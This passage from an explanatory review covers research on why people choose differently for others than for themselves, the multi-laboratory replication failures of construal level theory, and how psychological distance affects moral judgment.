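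Social values could explain why the pooled results differ between romance, health and money. But they don't obviously explain why Andersson and colleagues found a difference between choosing for oneself and for others when money could be lost, unless people have a separate norm for gambles with possible losses.

### Responsibility and blame

A surrogate may worry about being the cause of somebody else's bad luck. Charness and Jackson (2007), in *The Role of Responsibility in Strategic Risk-Taking*, studied this with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The payoffs were as follows, with player A's first:

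| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 9, 9 | 1, 8 |
| A hunts hare | 8, 1 | 8, 8 |

A hare is worth 8 whatever the other hunter does. If p is the chance that the other hunter goes after the stag, then hunting stag is worth 9p + 1(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 8 only when p is more than 7/8. A hunter who cares about the average payoff should therefore choose stag only if he is more than 87.5% sure the other hunter will do the same.

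In the experiment, 96 students in California played 15 rounds for themselves. In another 15 rounds, half of them made the decisions, and each of the others was a silent partner who received the same payoff as one of the deciders. People chose stag 61.2% of the time when playing for themselves and 43.9% of the time when they had a silent partner. Of the 48 people who made decisions in both versions, 32 played essentially the same way in each, and 14 of the other 16 were more cautious with a partner. This caution lowered the two hunters' average combined payoff from 16.47 to 15.81.

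Both hunters had partners, so each may have chosen the hare because they expected the other to play safe, as well as out of concern for their own partner. The stag is the better choice only if a hunter is more than 87.5% sure the other will hunt it too, so a slight loss of confidence is enough to make the hare better.

Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2015), in *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk*, avoided this problem by using lotteries, where nobody has to guess what another player will do. In their first experiment, 96 people in Munich made 40 choices each, half for themselves alone and half for themselves and an anonymous recipient who got the same payoff. All the lotteries had 50-50 odds. When only gains were possible, responsibility made people choose the safe option about 8 percentage points more often. When only losses were possible, it had no clear effect.

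In the second experiment, 120 people chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning €10. Being responsible for another person's payment as well as their own made them somewhat more cautious when the chance was 90%, but not when it was 10%. This is evidence against a general rule of being careful with other people's money. It also makes it unlikely that people were cautious only because paying two people doubled the money at stake, since higher stakes should have made them more cautious at 10% as well.

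Pahlke and colleagues suggest that responsibility exaggerates people's usual habits. People tend to play safe with likely gains and unlikely losses, and to gamble on unlikely gains and likely losses. Weaker feeling should make these habits milder in choices for others, so the two accounts predict opposite shifts in every case:

| Gamble | Usual choice for oneself | Shift for others if feelings are weaker | Shift for others if responsibility exaggerates habits |
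|---|---|---|---|
| Likely gain | Safe | More risk | Less risk |
| Unlikely gain | Risky | Less risk | More risk |
| Likely loss | Risky | Less risk | More risk |
| Unlikely loss | Safe | More risk | Less risk |

The evidence for the last column is uneven. Pahlke and colleagues found the extra caution over likely gains in both experiments, but the extra risk-taking for losses and unlikely gains was too small to distinguish from zero. Their participants also shared the outcome, which probably matters. Füllbrunn and Luhan found lower loss aversion only in people who had no stake of their own, and people with their own money at risk presumably feel the risk as strongly as they do when deciding only for themselves.

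Blame could explain why the caution appeared mainly with gains. The recipients in Munich saw each choice and marked whether they were satisfied with it. In the first experiment, when only gains were possible, they were satisfied with 87% of safe choices and 59% of risky ones. For losses the figures were closer, at 72% and 60%. The choosers never saw these ratings, but they may have guessed how people would react. They probably didn't think the recipients were more timid than themselves, because on average they rated themselves as more cautious than most people in the room. Pahlke and colleagues also cite a 2008 study of couples by Bateman and Munro, in which some people chose the safer option for their partner after correctly predicting that the partner would prefer the riskier one. Bateman and Munro attributed this to fear of recrimination.

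*Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* predicts that surrogates will be more cautious than usual over gains and more willing to gamble over losses, because they can take credit for picking a sure gain but have nobody else to blame if they pick a sure loss. The Munich experiments support the prediction about gains better than the one about losses.

Having to explain a choice may affect people differently from merely being responsible for it. In *Risk-taking for others under accountability* (2012), Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider had people make risky decisions for themselves and a passive recipient, and found that requiring them to justify their choices reduced loss aversion. Perhaps people choose whatever they can defend most easily, and it is hard to defend turning down a good bet because of a small possible loss. But accountability doesn't always help. *Advice versus choice*,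 Dana and Cain's review of research on advice, concludes that advisers with no money at stake lean towards caution, and that making them accountable can lower the quality of their advice.

Other experiments found no effect of responsibility on risk-taking. In *The Social Costs of Responsibility*, Humphrey and Renner (2011) found no effect in choices between lotteries, but people responsible for someone else's money did cooperate less in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Some of them may have felt they had no right to be generous with another person's money.

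### What people pay attention to

People may also choose differently for others because they consider and weigh information differently. *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice* (Danziger, Montal and Barkan, 2012) reports that a 1999 study by Laura Kray and Richard Gonzalez found that people making their own decisions about jobs and courses considered more information and weighted attributes more equally than advisers, who tended to rely on one important attribute.

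Changing only the weights can reverse a decision. Suppose the woman with the theatre offer gives each job marks out of 10 for interest, pay and security. The theatre gets 9, 3 and 3, and the insurance office gets 4, 7 and 7. With equal weights, the theatre averages 5 and the insurance office 6, so she stays. Her friend agrees with all her marks but gives interest a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. The theatre then scores 6.6 and the insurance office 5.2, so he tells her to go.

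Danziger and colleagues think advisers are more psychologically distant from the problem, so they think about it more abstractly and care more about ideals than practicalities. In one experiment, students read about a biology graduate who could either start seven years of medical school, a lifelong dream, or take a well-paid job at a drug company. Of those who imagined being the graduate, 43% chose medical school, while 69% of those advising him recommended it.

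The researchers then tried to change the advisers' outlook by asking them questions about health. Only 45% recommended medical school after answering questions about how to stay healthy, which were meant to make them think about practical details. Questions about why one should stay healthy made no difference (68%). In another experiment, 75% of advisers recommended medical school after imagining giving advice, compared with 54% after imagining making the choice themselves. Advisers apparently don't imagine themselves in the other person's position unless someone asks them to.

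These groups had only about 40 people each. If the tasks had no effect, differences as large as these would turn up by chance 3% to 5% of the time, so the evidence that the tasks changed the advice is fairly weak. The difference between advising and choosing is better established, since it also appeared with other dilemmas and in decisions with real consequences.

Advisers may be more idealistic because they don't have to live with the drawbacks of what they recommend. Someone who recommends medical school, for example, doesn't have to spend seven years there. In a scenario about volunteering for a charity, advisers were keener on volunteering than choosers were and thought of more reasons for it (3.1 versus 2.6), but both groups thought of about 2.3 reasons against it. Advisers did notice the drawbacks, then, but they may have given them less weight because they were thinking abstractly,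 or because the drawbacks would fall on someone else.

Advisers also ignored the other person's preference surprisingly often. Danziger and colleagues asked students to recommend a partner for coursework, either Ben, who finishes on time, or Adam, who makes people feel comfortable about speaking up. Even when the person asking for advice said he preferred Ben, half the advisers recommended Adam. The person asking could still choose Ben, though. A surrogate, who makes the decision, might be more careful to respect such a preference.

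People can pay attention to fewer attributes without searching for information in a more biased way. Danziger and colleagues cite experiments by Eva Jonas and Dieter Frey in which people who had made a preliminary decision for themselves were more likely than advisers to look for information that confirmed that decision. A friend may therefore read about the theatre's finances with a more open mind than the woman who already wants to work there, but still give them less weight than she does.

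Another explanation, proposed by Polman, is that people concentrate on possible gains when choosing for others and on avoiding losses when choosing for themselves. In one of his experiments, people who had made romantic decisions for someone else reported focusing more on gains than people who had decided for themselves. But they reported this after choosing, so the choice may have caused the focus. Stone and colleagues also doubt that Polman's explanation would hold for physical danger, where their own participants were more protective of friends than of themselves.

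The distinction between desirable and practical features explains their results better. About 49% of students would keep their own seat next to a passenger with flu, but only 16% would leave a friend there. Staying healthy is desirable, and having to ask a flight attendant for another seat is a practical drawback. Similarly, 58% would ask an attractive person to dance, but 91% would have a friend do it. The dance is desirable, and the awkwardness of asking is a practical drawback. However, social values predict the same choices, since people approve of both health and romance, so we can't tell from these experiments which account is right.

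### Where the accounts disagree

The theatre job is both more appealing and riskier than the insurance job, so several causes could lead to the same advice. We can separate some of them by changing which job is risky. Suppose the theatre job is permanent, and the alternative is a dull sales job that pays more on average but only on commission. Suppose too that the friend would be cautious about his own career. The table shows which way each account would shift his advice from what he would choose for himself.

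| Account | Risky theatre job or secure insurance job | Secure theatre job or risky sales job |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker feelings | Towards the theatre | Towards sales |
| Responsibility and blame | Towards insurance | Towards the theatre |
| Attention to what is desirable | Towards the theatre | Towards the theatre |
| Social values | Depends on what their circle admires | Depends on what their circle admires |

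In the original case, he feels little of her dread of unemployment and thinks mostly about how much she would love the work, so weaker feelings and attention both lead him to say "go". Fear of blame leads him to say "stay", especially if she will call him when the theatre closes. If the theatre job is the secure one, weaker feelings and attention have opposite effects on his advice, and fear of blame leads him to recommend the theatre. We can't predict the effect of social values until we know whether their friends admire following a dream or financial security, which is why Stone and colleagues measured the values first.

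### How a small average can hide large effects

If several of these causes operate at once, they may cancel out on average without cancelling out in each situation. Suppose weaker feelings push choices towards risk by a standardised difference of 0.3 on average, while responsibility pushes them towards caution by 0.3. The average effect is then zero. But the strength of each push depends on the situation. If each varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, and they vary independently, the net effect has a standard deviation of

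√(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28.

If the net effects follow a bell curve, about a third of situations would show a self-other difference of more than 0.28 in either direction. That is roughly the size of the average effect in the pooled health studies. Individuals may differ in the same way, with one surrogate thinking mainly of blame while another is mostly curious about how the gamble will turn out.

Researchers have found several conditions that seem to affect whether people choose differently for others. *Decision makers use social information to update their preferences* lists the number of people affected, the possibility of losses, and whether participants have competitive or helpful motives. The study itself found that people chose for others much as they did for themselves.

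A small average difference is weak evidence that these causes cancel out, though, because we would also see one if none of them mattered much. Strong opposing causes would normally make results vary between studies, but the pooled money studies agreed closely, although that agreement was suspiciously close. With four explanations available, it is also easy to find one that fits any result afterwards. A better test would remove one cause and leave the others in place. For instance, if recipients could never learn that a person had made the choice, fear of blame should fade while weaker feelings remain, and people who are cautious with their own money should become bolder with a stranger's.

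## Whether distance makes thinking more abstract

The friend who tells the woman to take the theatre job may be picturing the job more abstractly than she does. Danziger and colleagues use construal level theory to explain idealistic advice this way. The theory has inspired hundreds of experiments, but researchers who repeated some of them with many more people mostly found very small effects or none. Psychologists disagree about whether the theory or the new experiments are flawed.

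### From distance to choice

According to the theory, distance affects choices by changing how abstractly people picture something, which in turn changes what they want.

People can think of almost anything more or less abstractly. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a piece of pie, which someone can think of as homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust or simply as dessert. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, someone thinks of a friend's wedding a year away as a celebration of two people's love, but the day before, they think more about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

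The theory links abstraction to distance because the main features of things change less than their details do. Soderberg and colleagues compare asking someone to play a CD with asking them to play some music. The request for music makes sense almost anywhere because it doesn't depend on people having CDs. So anyone planning for next year, or for a stranger, does better to think about music than about CDs. Similarly, the driver who sets her car's software on Sunday can't know which car will try to merge on Monday or how big the gap will be, but she can know that she wants to be considerate.

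In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, Trope and Liberman expect all four kinds of distance to make thinking more abstract, because people measure each of them from the same reference point.

This reasoning explains why it would be useful to think abstractly about distant things, but it is more useful in some cases than in others. Brushing your teeth next year will be much like brushing them tomorrow, so someone imagining it loses nothing by picturing the details. The theory still predicts that people will think about next year's brushing more abstractly, because it treats the link between distance and abstraction as a general feature of the mind. Many of the experiments use everyday activities like this one.

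Abstraction is often linked to choice through a trade-off between desirability (how good the result would be) and feasibility (how easy it would be to get there). The theory counts desirability as a main feature and feasibility as a detail, so people should care more about desirability when an option is distant. Soderberg and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Todorov, Goren and Trope, in which participants rated how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns. When a campaign was unlikely to take place, participants became keener on attractive offers and less keen on convenient ones.

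The same pattern appears when people judge others' work. In a 2008 experiment by Liviatan, Trope and Liberman, participants judged short stories by a writer who took either the same courses as they did or different ones. They gave more weight to the quality of the writing when the writer took different courses, and more weight to the writer's ability in an unrelated field when the writer took the same courses.

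Neither result shows that abstraction was the cause. People may ignore the inconvenience of an unlikely campaign because they don't expect to face it. To test the theory's explanation, researchers also need to measure abstraction.

### Measuring abstraction

The most common measure is the Behavior Identification Form, which the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 activities, such as making a list, painting a room and brushing teeth, and offers two descriptions of each. People choose the one they prefer. For "locking a door", the options are:

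- putting a key in the lock
- securing the house

Putting a key in the lock is a step in locking a door, and securing the house is the purpose of locking it. A person's score is the number of times they choose the purpose over the step, so a higher score means more abstract thinking.

In their 1998 study of time, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 of the activities either tomorrow or next year. People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions (d = 0.92). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the "next year" group would outscore one from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time.

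In 2006, Fujita and colleagues ran a similar study of spatial distance with 68 students in New York. The students imagined that they had moved to a new apartment just outside New York, about 3 miles away, or just outside Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. For each of 13 activities, such as locking a door or painting a room, they then chose between descriptions. Students who imagined living near Los Angeles chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.55).

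Both estimates are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.18 to 1.66 for time and 0.06 to 1.03 for space. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 32 people in two equal groups, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.72. If the true effect of time were 0.2, an experiment of that size could detect it only by overestimating it more than threefold.

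### What the earlier experiments add up to

Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers. They found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction, and a similar effect on the judgments and choices that abstraction should influence. The effects appeared across different years, settings and research groups. Their size depended on how far apart in time the near and distant events were, and on whether the measure could register both abstract and concrete thinking or only one.

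If researchers publish only the experiments that work, the average published effect will be too large, however many studies a meta-analysis includes. Soderberg and colleagues tried to correct for this, and the 95% confidence interval for their corrected estimate of distance's effect on abstraction was still above zero, with a lower bound of 0.23.

In 2024, Maier and colleagues applied a newer correction to the same data. Calderon and colleagues report that this reanalysis put the effect of distance on abstraction near zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than experiments of that size should have produced, even if the effects were real.

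The new correction, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, averages the estimates of many statistical models, including some that assume there is no effect at all. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post about the method, warns that this can pull a real effect towards zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the models with an effect put it at 0.2 and together get 30% of the weight, while models without one get the other 70%. The average is then

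0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.06,

even though no model estimates the effect at 0.06. The models with an effect may themselves give estimates that are too low if they start from the assumption that effects are usually small. So the figure near zero is not strong evidence that distance has no effect. The surplus of positive results is a separate reason to distrust the published average.

Calderon and colleagues report that the median earlier experiment on distance and abstraction had 70 participants. For half of the experiments, an effect had to be about 0.68 or larger to be detected at least 80% of the time. Researchers can't recover the missing results by recalculating the published ones, but they can run new experiments and commit to publishing whatever they find.

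### A test in 78 laboratories

Calderon and colleagues did this on a large scale in a study published in its final form in 2026. They submitted their plan for peer review before collecting data, and 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions then tested 11,775 people. Most participants were students, 69% were women, and the average age was about 22.

The researchers wanted to repeat one published experiment for each kind of distance. Their selection should have favoured the theory, because they excluded experiments that others had failed to replicate and those whose original results had not fully supported the theory. Liberman and Trope's study of time and Fujita and colleagues' study of space met these criteria. No experiment on social distance or likelihood did, so the researchers adapted the design of the other two to test those distances.

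They also tested five measures of abstraction by telling people to imagine events in concrete or abstract terms. Only the Behavior Identification Form worked as intended, and the instructions had a large effect on its scores (d = 1.42). If distance had much effect on how people think about the purposes and steps of actions, the form should have been able to detect it.

In each laboratory, a computer randomly assigned every participant to one of the four experiments, and to either its close or its distant version. In the time experiment, participants imagined doing things tomorrow or next year. In the space experiment, they imagined having moved near the city they were in or near a distant city in the same country. Swedish participants in Gothenburg, for example, imagined living just outside either Gothenburg or Kiruna, which is over 1,200 km away.

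In the social experiment, participants imagined someone else doing the activities. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, aged 26, who had a similar education and shared several of her interests, or about Paul, aged 44, who had a very different education and shared none of her interests. In the likelihood experiment, participants imagined that a friend had asked for help moving house but would move only if he got a new job. He thought his chance of getting it was either 95% or 5%.

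The table shows the average number of abstract descriptions that people chose. A positive d agrees with the theory.

| Distance | Activities | Close version | Distant version | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 19 | 9.09 | 9.41 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 13 | 8.31 | 8.41 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | 25 | 10.60 | 9.28 | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | 9 | 4.53 | 4.62 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

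Only distance in time had a statistically significant effect in the direction the theory predicts, and it was about 9% as large as the original effect. People who imagined next year instead of tomorrow chose, on average, about a third of one more abstract description out of 19. Distance in space and likelihood had no clear effect, and social distance had an effect in the opposite direction to the prediction.

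Chance is a poor explanation for these results, because each experiment had about 2,900 participants and would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.2. All four intervals also lie below 0.23, the lower end of the interval that Soderberg and colleagues calculated after their own correction. The results varied between laboratories no more than we would expect by chance, so large effects in some laboratories did not cancel out opposite effects in others.

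Even the effect of time is hard to interpret. Of the 19 activities, five showed a clear shift towards the abstract description and five showed a clear shift the other way. If distance in time generally made people think more abstractly, such reversals should be rare. Perhaps people picture certain activities differently when they imagine doing them next year, for reasons specific to those activities. For example, they may expect to have moved house by then and have a new room to paint.

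### Why the social result went the wrong way

Before the experiments began, a reviewer warned that the form's abstract descriptions might simply sound nicer, and that people might choose nicer descriptions for someone like themselves. About 600 people rated the descriptions, and they rated the abstract ones as more positive. The difference was d = 0.67 when people rated each description alone and d = 0.75 when they compared the two descriptions of an activity.

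The researchers looked for the problem in data from a similar experiment by Yan, Sengupta and Hong, published in 2016, and found that controlling for positivity did not change the effect of social distance. They went ahead with the form but planned to check their own data for the problem.

In the new data, positivity mattered a great deal. Let v be how much more positive the abstract description of an activity is than the concrete one. The model that Calderon and colleagues fitted gives the effect of a dissimilar person on the log odds of choosing the abstract description as

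effect = 0.01 − 0.34v.

When the two descriptions are equally positive, v is 0 and it hardly matters whom people imagine. When v is 1, the effect is −0.33, which means that imagining Paul instead of Hannah multiplies the odds of choosing the abstract description by about 0.72. If people choose it 50% of the time for Hannah, they choose it about 42% of the time for Paul. The theory predicts the opposite, but politeness or fellow feeling towards Hannah would explain this result.

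After this adjustment, the effect of social distance was 0.006, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. The apparent effect opposite to the prediction disappeared, and no effect in the predicted direction emerged. The adjusted figure depends on activities whose two descriptions are equally positive, and the form has few of those, so a form with neutral wording would give better evidence.

For time, the adjustment moved the result slightly in the theory's favor. When both descriptions were equally positive, the effect was 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19. That figure is for single answers, and effects usually look larger in total scores because some of the random variation averages out. Even doubled, it would be only about a quarter of the original 0.92.

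### Objections to the test

Defenders of the theory argue in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, that the project fell short of normal research standards. They say that many participants were inattentive, that some weren't native speakers of the language in which they took part, and that some translations changed the meaning of the materials. They also argue that the manipulations (the instructions meant to make things seem close or distant) were confusing, weak or mixed up with positivity, and that the project did not properly check whether they worked.

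The complaint about attention has some merit. After filling out the form, participants had to pick which version they had read from six options, and 17.4% got it wrong. In the time experiment, 21.5% did. Someone guessing at random would be right one time in six, so the share who weren't paying attention to the time was probably closer to 26%.

But inattention can't explain most of the gap between the old and new results. When the researchers excluded everyone who had answered wrongly, the effect of time was still 0.08, although its interval just included zero (−0.004 to 0.17). The other results changed little. If attentive people showed the original effect of 0.92 and inattentive people showed none, about 91% of participants would have had to be inattentive for the average to be 0.08.

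The laboratories used 15 languages. A separate translator put each translation back into the original language to check that it still meant the same thing. This catches obvious errors, but an accurate translation can still weaken the contrast between a purpose and a step. If translation were the main problem, we would expect the effects to differ between languages, and the researchers found no evidence that they did. That comparison is less useful for judging the complaint about non-native speakers, because it grouped people by the language of the experiment rather than by their native language.

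The dispute about whether the manipulations worked is harder to settle. At the end of the session, each participant read the close or distant version of an experiment they hadn't taken part in and rated how distant it felt, from 1 to 7. The distant versions felt more distant in all four experiments, and the differences were large, with a d of 0.98 for time, 1.22 for space, 1.58 for social distance and 1.98 for likelihood. Laboratories with larger differences did not find larger effects on abstraction.

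Still, the defenders have a point about the question on time. Participants rated how distant "something taking place" tomorrow or next year felt, with no mention of the activities on the form. People can agree that next year is far off and still picture brushing their teeth exactly as they did this morning. A d of 0.98 is also surprisingly small for tomorrow versus next year. It means that a random person rating "next year" would give a higher number than a random person rating "tomorrow" only about 76% of the time. One reason may be that nobody rated both, so some people may have been comparing next year with the next decade.

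Some changes from the original study of time may also have affected the results. Participants in 1998 also described seven activities in their own words, which might have made the distance more vivid. The new version left this out. The English instructions said "next year" where the original had "the next year", because the researchers thought it sounded more natural. To someone taking part in December, "next year" could mean in a few weeks.

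The objection that the manipulation was too weak also applies to the original experiments, in which Liberman and Trope's participants likewise imagined doing everyday things tomorrow or next year. If that instruction is too weak to change how people think, it is hard to see how it produced a d of 0.92 with 32 people. About two thirds of the new participants also took part in a laboratory, and their results did not clearly differ from those of people who took part online. This weakens a possible defense that the instruction worked better on paper, in a quiet room, with attentive students.

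Calderon and colleagues and their critics largely agree that positivity distorted the social experiment. The critics consider this a flaw in the test, but Calderon and colleagues find no effect in either direction after adjusting for positivity.

The critics also reanalysed some of the project's data and ran a new experiment. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* reports an effect of time on abstraction in both. The project also found a small effect of time, so these results contradict it only if the effect is much larger than 0.08. They make it more plausible that time has some effect, but give less support to the broader claim that space, social distance and likelihood work in the same way.

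A better measure might narrow the disagreement. Calderon and colleagues cite 2023 work by Nguyen and colleagues suggesting that a modified version of the form may show larger and more reliable effects of time. The measure would be most convincing if researchers on both sides agreed to use it before seeing any results.

### Other replications

*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 randomly selected published studies of the theory, each with two and a half times as many people as the original, for a total of 6,513 participants. Random selection avoids the problem with repeating just two experiments, which could mislead us, even if done perfectly, if those two happened to be unusually weak.

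Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation of less than 0.10 (a d of less than about 0.20 for two equal groups), significantly smaller than in the original studies. The one success is weak evidence for the theory, because about one in 20 tests of nonexistent effects will reach the usual 5% significance level by chance.

The average replication had about 326 participants, so the replications probably missed some real but small effects. With that many people in two equal groups, an experiment has only about a 44% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. But if every effect were that large, we would expect eight or nine replications to succeed, and only one did.

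Calderon and colleagues also review the few earlier replications. Some gave mixed results, and others found no effect or the opposite of the original effect. One found that time affected abstraction in the expected direction, but much less than in the original study.

Trautmann (2019), in *Distance from a distance*, tested the theory's further prediction that extra distance matters less when something is already far away. A two-year wait, for example, should feel shorter if it concerns a distant group of people. Maglio, Trope and Liberman had reported eight supporting experiments in 2013, and two more in a working paper.

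In one experiment, people chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one. Under the theory, the unlikely prize is more distant, and that extra distance should put people off less if the lottery is already far away. Among participants in New York, 40% chose the unlikely prize when the lottery was in Chicago, compared with 17% when it was in New York. In another experiment, students expected to pay about $27 for a seven-mile taxi ride in New York and about $21 for one in Los Angeles, as if the distant ride were shorter.

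Trautmann ran similar experiments with Dutch students in Tilburg. They made choices or judgments either for themselves and their own city or for people or places in Groningen, 270 km away. The table also includes an experiment he had published with Gijs van de Kuilen in 2012.

| Question | People | Near | Far | Predicted for far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the unlikely prize (2012) | 70 | 57% | 40% | Higher |
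| Share choosing the unlikely prize (2019) | 174 | 28% | 25% | Higher |
| Expected taxi fare, first attempt | 75 | €9.28 | €10.59 | Lower |
| Expected taxi fare, second attempt | 164 | €9.59 | €10.21 | Lower |
| How long two years feel, from 1 to 7 | 102 | 3.33 | 3.06 | Lower |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and only the last was in the predicted direction. The lottery experiments differed from the original in several ways. For instance, the 2019 version asked people either to choose for themselves or to advise an acquaintance in Groningen, so it mixed social distance with spatial distance. The taxi experiments followed the original more closely. These experiments are evidence about whether the different kinds of distance are interchangeable, but none measured abstraction, so they can't show whether distance makes people think more abstractly.

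### What counts as far away

The deeper problem, Trautmann argues, is that the theory is too vague to disprove, because it doesn't specify how far away something must be to count as distant. If an exam in two weeks has no effect on how abstractly students think, a defender of the theory can always reply that two weeks wasn't far enough.

Likelihood raises a further difficulty, because when an event is unlikely, its absence is likely. A 10% chance of winning $20 is also a 90% chance of winning nothing, so it isn't obvious whether people should experience the gamble as distant or close. The same applies to the friend with a 5% chance of getting the job, who is unlikely to need help moving and therefore very likely not to need it.

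With social distance, even which of two people is closer can be unclear, so researchers can choose whichever answer fits their results. Trautmann asks, for example, whether a good friend one sees once a year is closer than a colleague one sees almost every day but hardly knows.

Trautmann proposed that the theory's supporters endorse a standard check of whether a manipulation changes how abstractly people think. Researchers would then count a result for or against the theory only if the manipulation passed this check. This would suit experiments on choices, where a failure to find an effect could mean either that the manipulation was too weak or that abstraction doesn't affect the choice. It wouldn't settle the dispute over the 78 laboratories, because they were testing whether thinking became more abstract in the first place. To settle it, researchers would need an agreed check of whether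 the events on the form felt distant.

A second commentary on the project, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises concerns about the project's design and measures. Instead of declaring the theory a success or a failure, it recommends organising the theory and its evidence so that other researchers can easily find, combine and reuse them, and can revise the theory as results come in. This would make it easier to see which claims have survived. It would work better if supporters also specified in advance which results would lead them to give up a claim, since otherwise they could keep revising the theory to fit any result.

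### From abstraction to choices

The 78 laboratories tested only whether distance makes thinking more abstract, not whether distance or abstract thinking changes people's choices. Distance could therefore affect what people choose, including how closely they follow their moral principles, even if it hardly affects how they fill out the form.

But a weak first step makes it hard for abstraction to explain large effects on choices. In a simple model, the effect that distance has on a choice through abstraction is the product of two numbers:

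effect through abstraction = a × b,

where a is how much distance raises abstraction and b is how much abstraction changes the choice, both in standard deviations. With an a of 0.08 and a generous b of 0.5, the result is 0.04. To produce a medium-sized effect of 0.5, b would have to be 6.25, so that a modest difference in abstraction would swing the choice enormously. If distance does have medium-sized effects on choices, most of the effect must come by some other route.

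The form covers purposes and steps, but the theory also includes other differences in abstraction, such as thinking in broad or narrow categories, and distance may affect those more. Alternatively, distance may change people's incentives or feelings directly, since advisers don't have to live with the drawbacks of what they recommend.

The new results also don't affect experiments that change abstraction directly, without changing distance. Danziger and colleagues ran one of these and found fairly weak evidence that thinking about practical details makes advisers less idealistic.

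The social experiment also compared similar people with dissimilar ones, rather than oneself with someone else. People know far more about their own lives than about anyone else's, and may picture their own problems in more detail for that reason alone. So the new results are stronger evidence against the general theory behind Danziger and colleagues' explanation than against their specific claim that people think more abstractly about a friend's dilemma than about their own.

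## Distance, moral principles and generosity

Distance may change how generous people are, even if it hardly makes their thinking more abstract. People can promise to be generous next month without giving anything up today, but most care less about strangers than about friends. Distance in time can therefore make people more generous, while distance from the person affected can make them less so. Most experiments have studied only one of these distances at a time.

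### Principles and excuses

Construal level theory treats moral principles as main features and circumstances as details. It predicts that people judge distant acts more by principle and pay less attention to excuses. In *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) tested this with stories in which somebody breaks a widely shared rule but does no obvious harm. In one, a brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception and tell nobody. In another, a family eats a dog killed by a car. In a third, a woman cuts up an old national flag for cleaning rags.

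In one experiment, 58 people imagined the acts happening either tomorrow or next year, and those who imagined next year judged them more harshly. In another, 40 people judged such acts from their own point of view or that of someone they knew, and their judgments were harsher from the other person's point of view. A third experiment, with 47 people, used good deeds that had a less admirable side, such as a fashion company's gift to the poor that also raises its sales. People found these deeds more virtuous when they imagined them a year away.

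Agerström and Björklund applied the same idea to people's own conduct in the five experiments of *Moral concerns are greater for temporally distant events* (2009). People thinking about the distant future said they would be more likely to act altruistically, and feel guiltier about acting selfishly, than people thinking about the near future. The effect appeared mainly among those with strong moral values, as one would expect if distance brings out principles people already hold. In a second paper, *Temporal Distance and Moral Concerns* (2009), they found that people also judged others' questionable behaviour more harshly when it was set further in the future.

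A press release about Agerström's dissertation, on the science news service idw, gives the example of donating blood. In it, someone asked about a distant appointment thinks of helping others, while someone asked about a near one thinks of the needle. But the needle is also a real drawback, and a person who agrees to a distant appointment doesn't have to face it yet. People may remember the needle but mind it less when it is months away.

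Some evolutionary theories predict the opposite effect of distance on moral judgment. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* argues that condemning someone risks retaliation from the offender or their allies, and that most of the benefits of doing so arise nearby. It therefore predicts that people will judge nearby wrongs most harshly. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* tested this idea in very different communities and found that people generally judged harmful acts less severely if they had happened long ago or far away. These results make it less likely that distance of every kind makes people stricter, but they don't directly contradict the experiments on harmless future acts, because they concern past acts that did real harm.

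### When the results reversed

Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, aimed to extend the work of Eyal and colleagues by changing abstraction directly. They had 34 American students answer a chain of questions about either why or how they would stay healthy, and then judge the flag, dog and incest stories and one about cheating in an exam. Students who answered the more abstract "why" questions gave an average harshness rating of 2.55 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 3.67 for those who answered "how" questions (d of about 1.1). The "why" questions had been expected to make students stricter.

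Three more experiments gave similar results. In one, students judged more familiar misconduct, such as leaving a friend who might have alcohol poisoning. Afterwards, those who had answered "why" questions also described the stories in more abstract language, so the questions seem to have changed how they thought. In another, students rated good deeds as less moral after "why" questions than after "how" questions. In the last, students named either broader categories for dogs, birds and fish or particular examples of them, and those who named categories judged the wrongdoing more mildly.

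Gong and Medin then repeated the original experiment on time, with materials that Eyal supplied. Their students judged acts set tomorrow more harshly than acts set next year, again the opposite of the original result. None of the five experiments had more than 46 participants, so their estimates are imprecise, but the same is true of the experiments they contradict.

In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić (2014) ran larger tests of both sets of findings with students in Belgrade. They published their plans in advance, and both original teams supplied materials. In the table, a positive g is consistent with construal level theory.

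| What the researchers varied | Acts judged | People | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow or next year | Wrong | 116 | −0.06 | −0.43 to 0.31 |
| Own or another person's viewpoint | Wrong | 105 | 0.62 | 0.22 to 1.01 |
| Tomorrow or next year | Good | 84 | −0.26 | −0.69 to 0.17 |
| "How" or "why" questions | Wrong | 48 | −0.68 | −1.26 to −0.10 |

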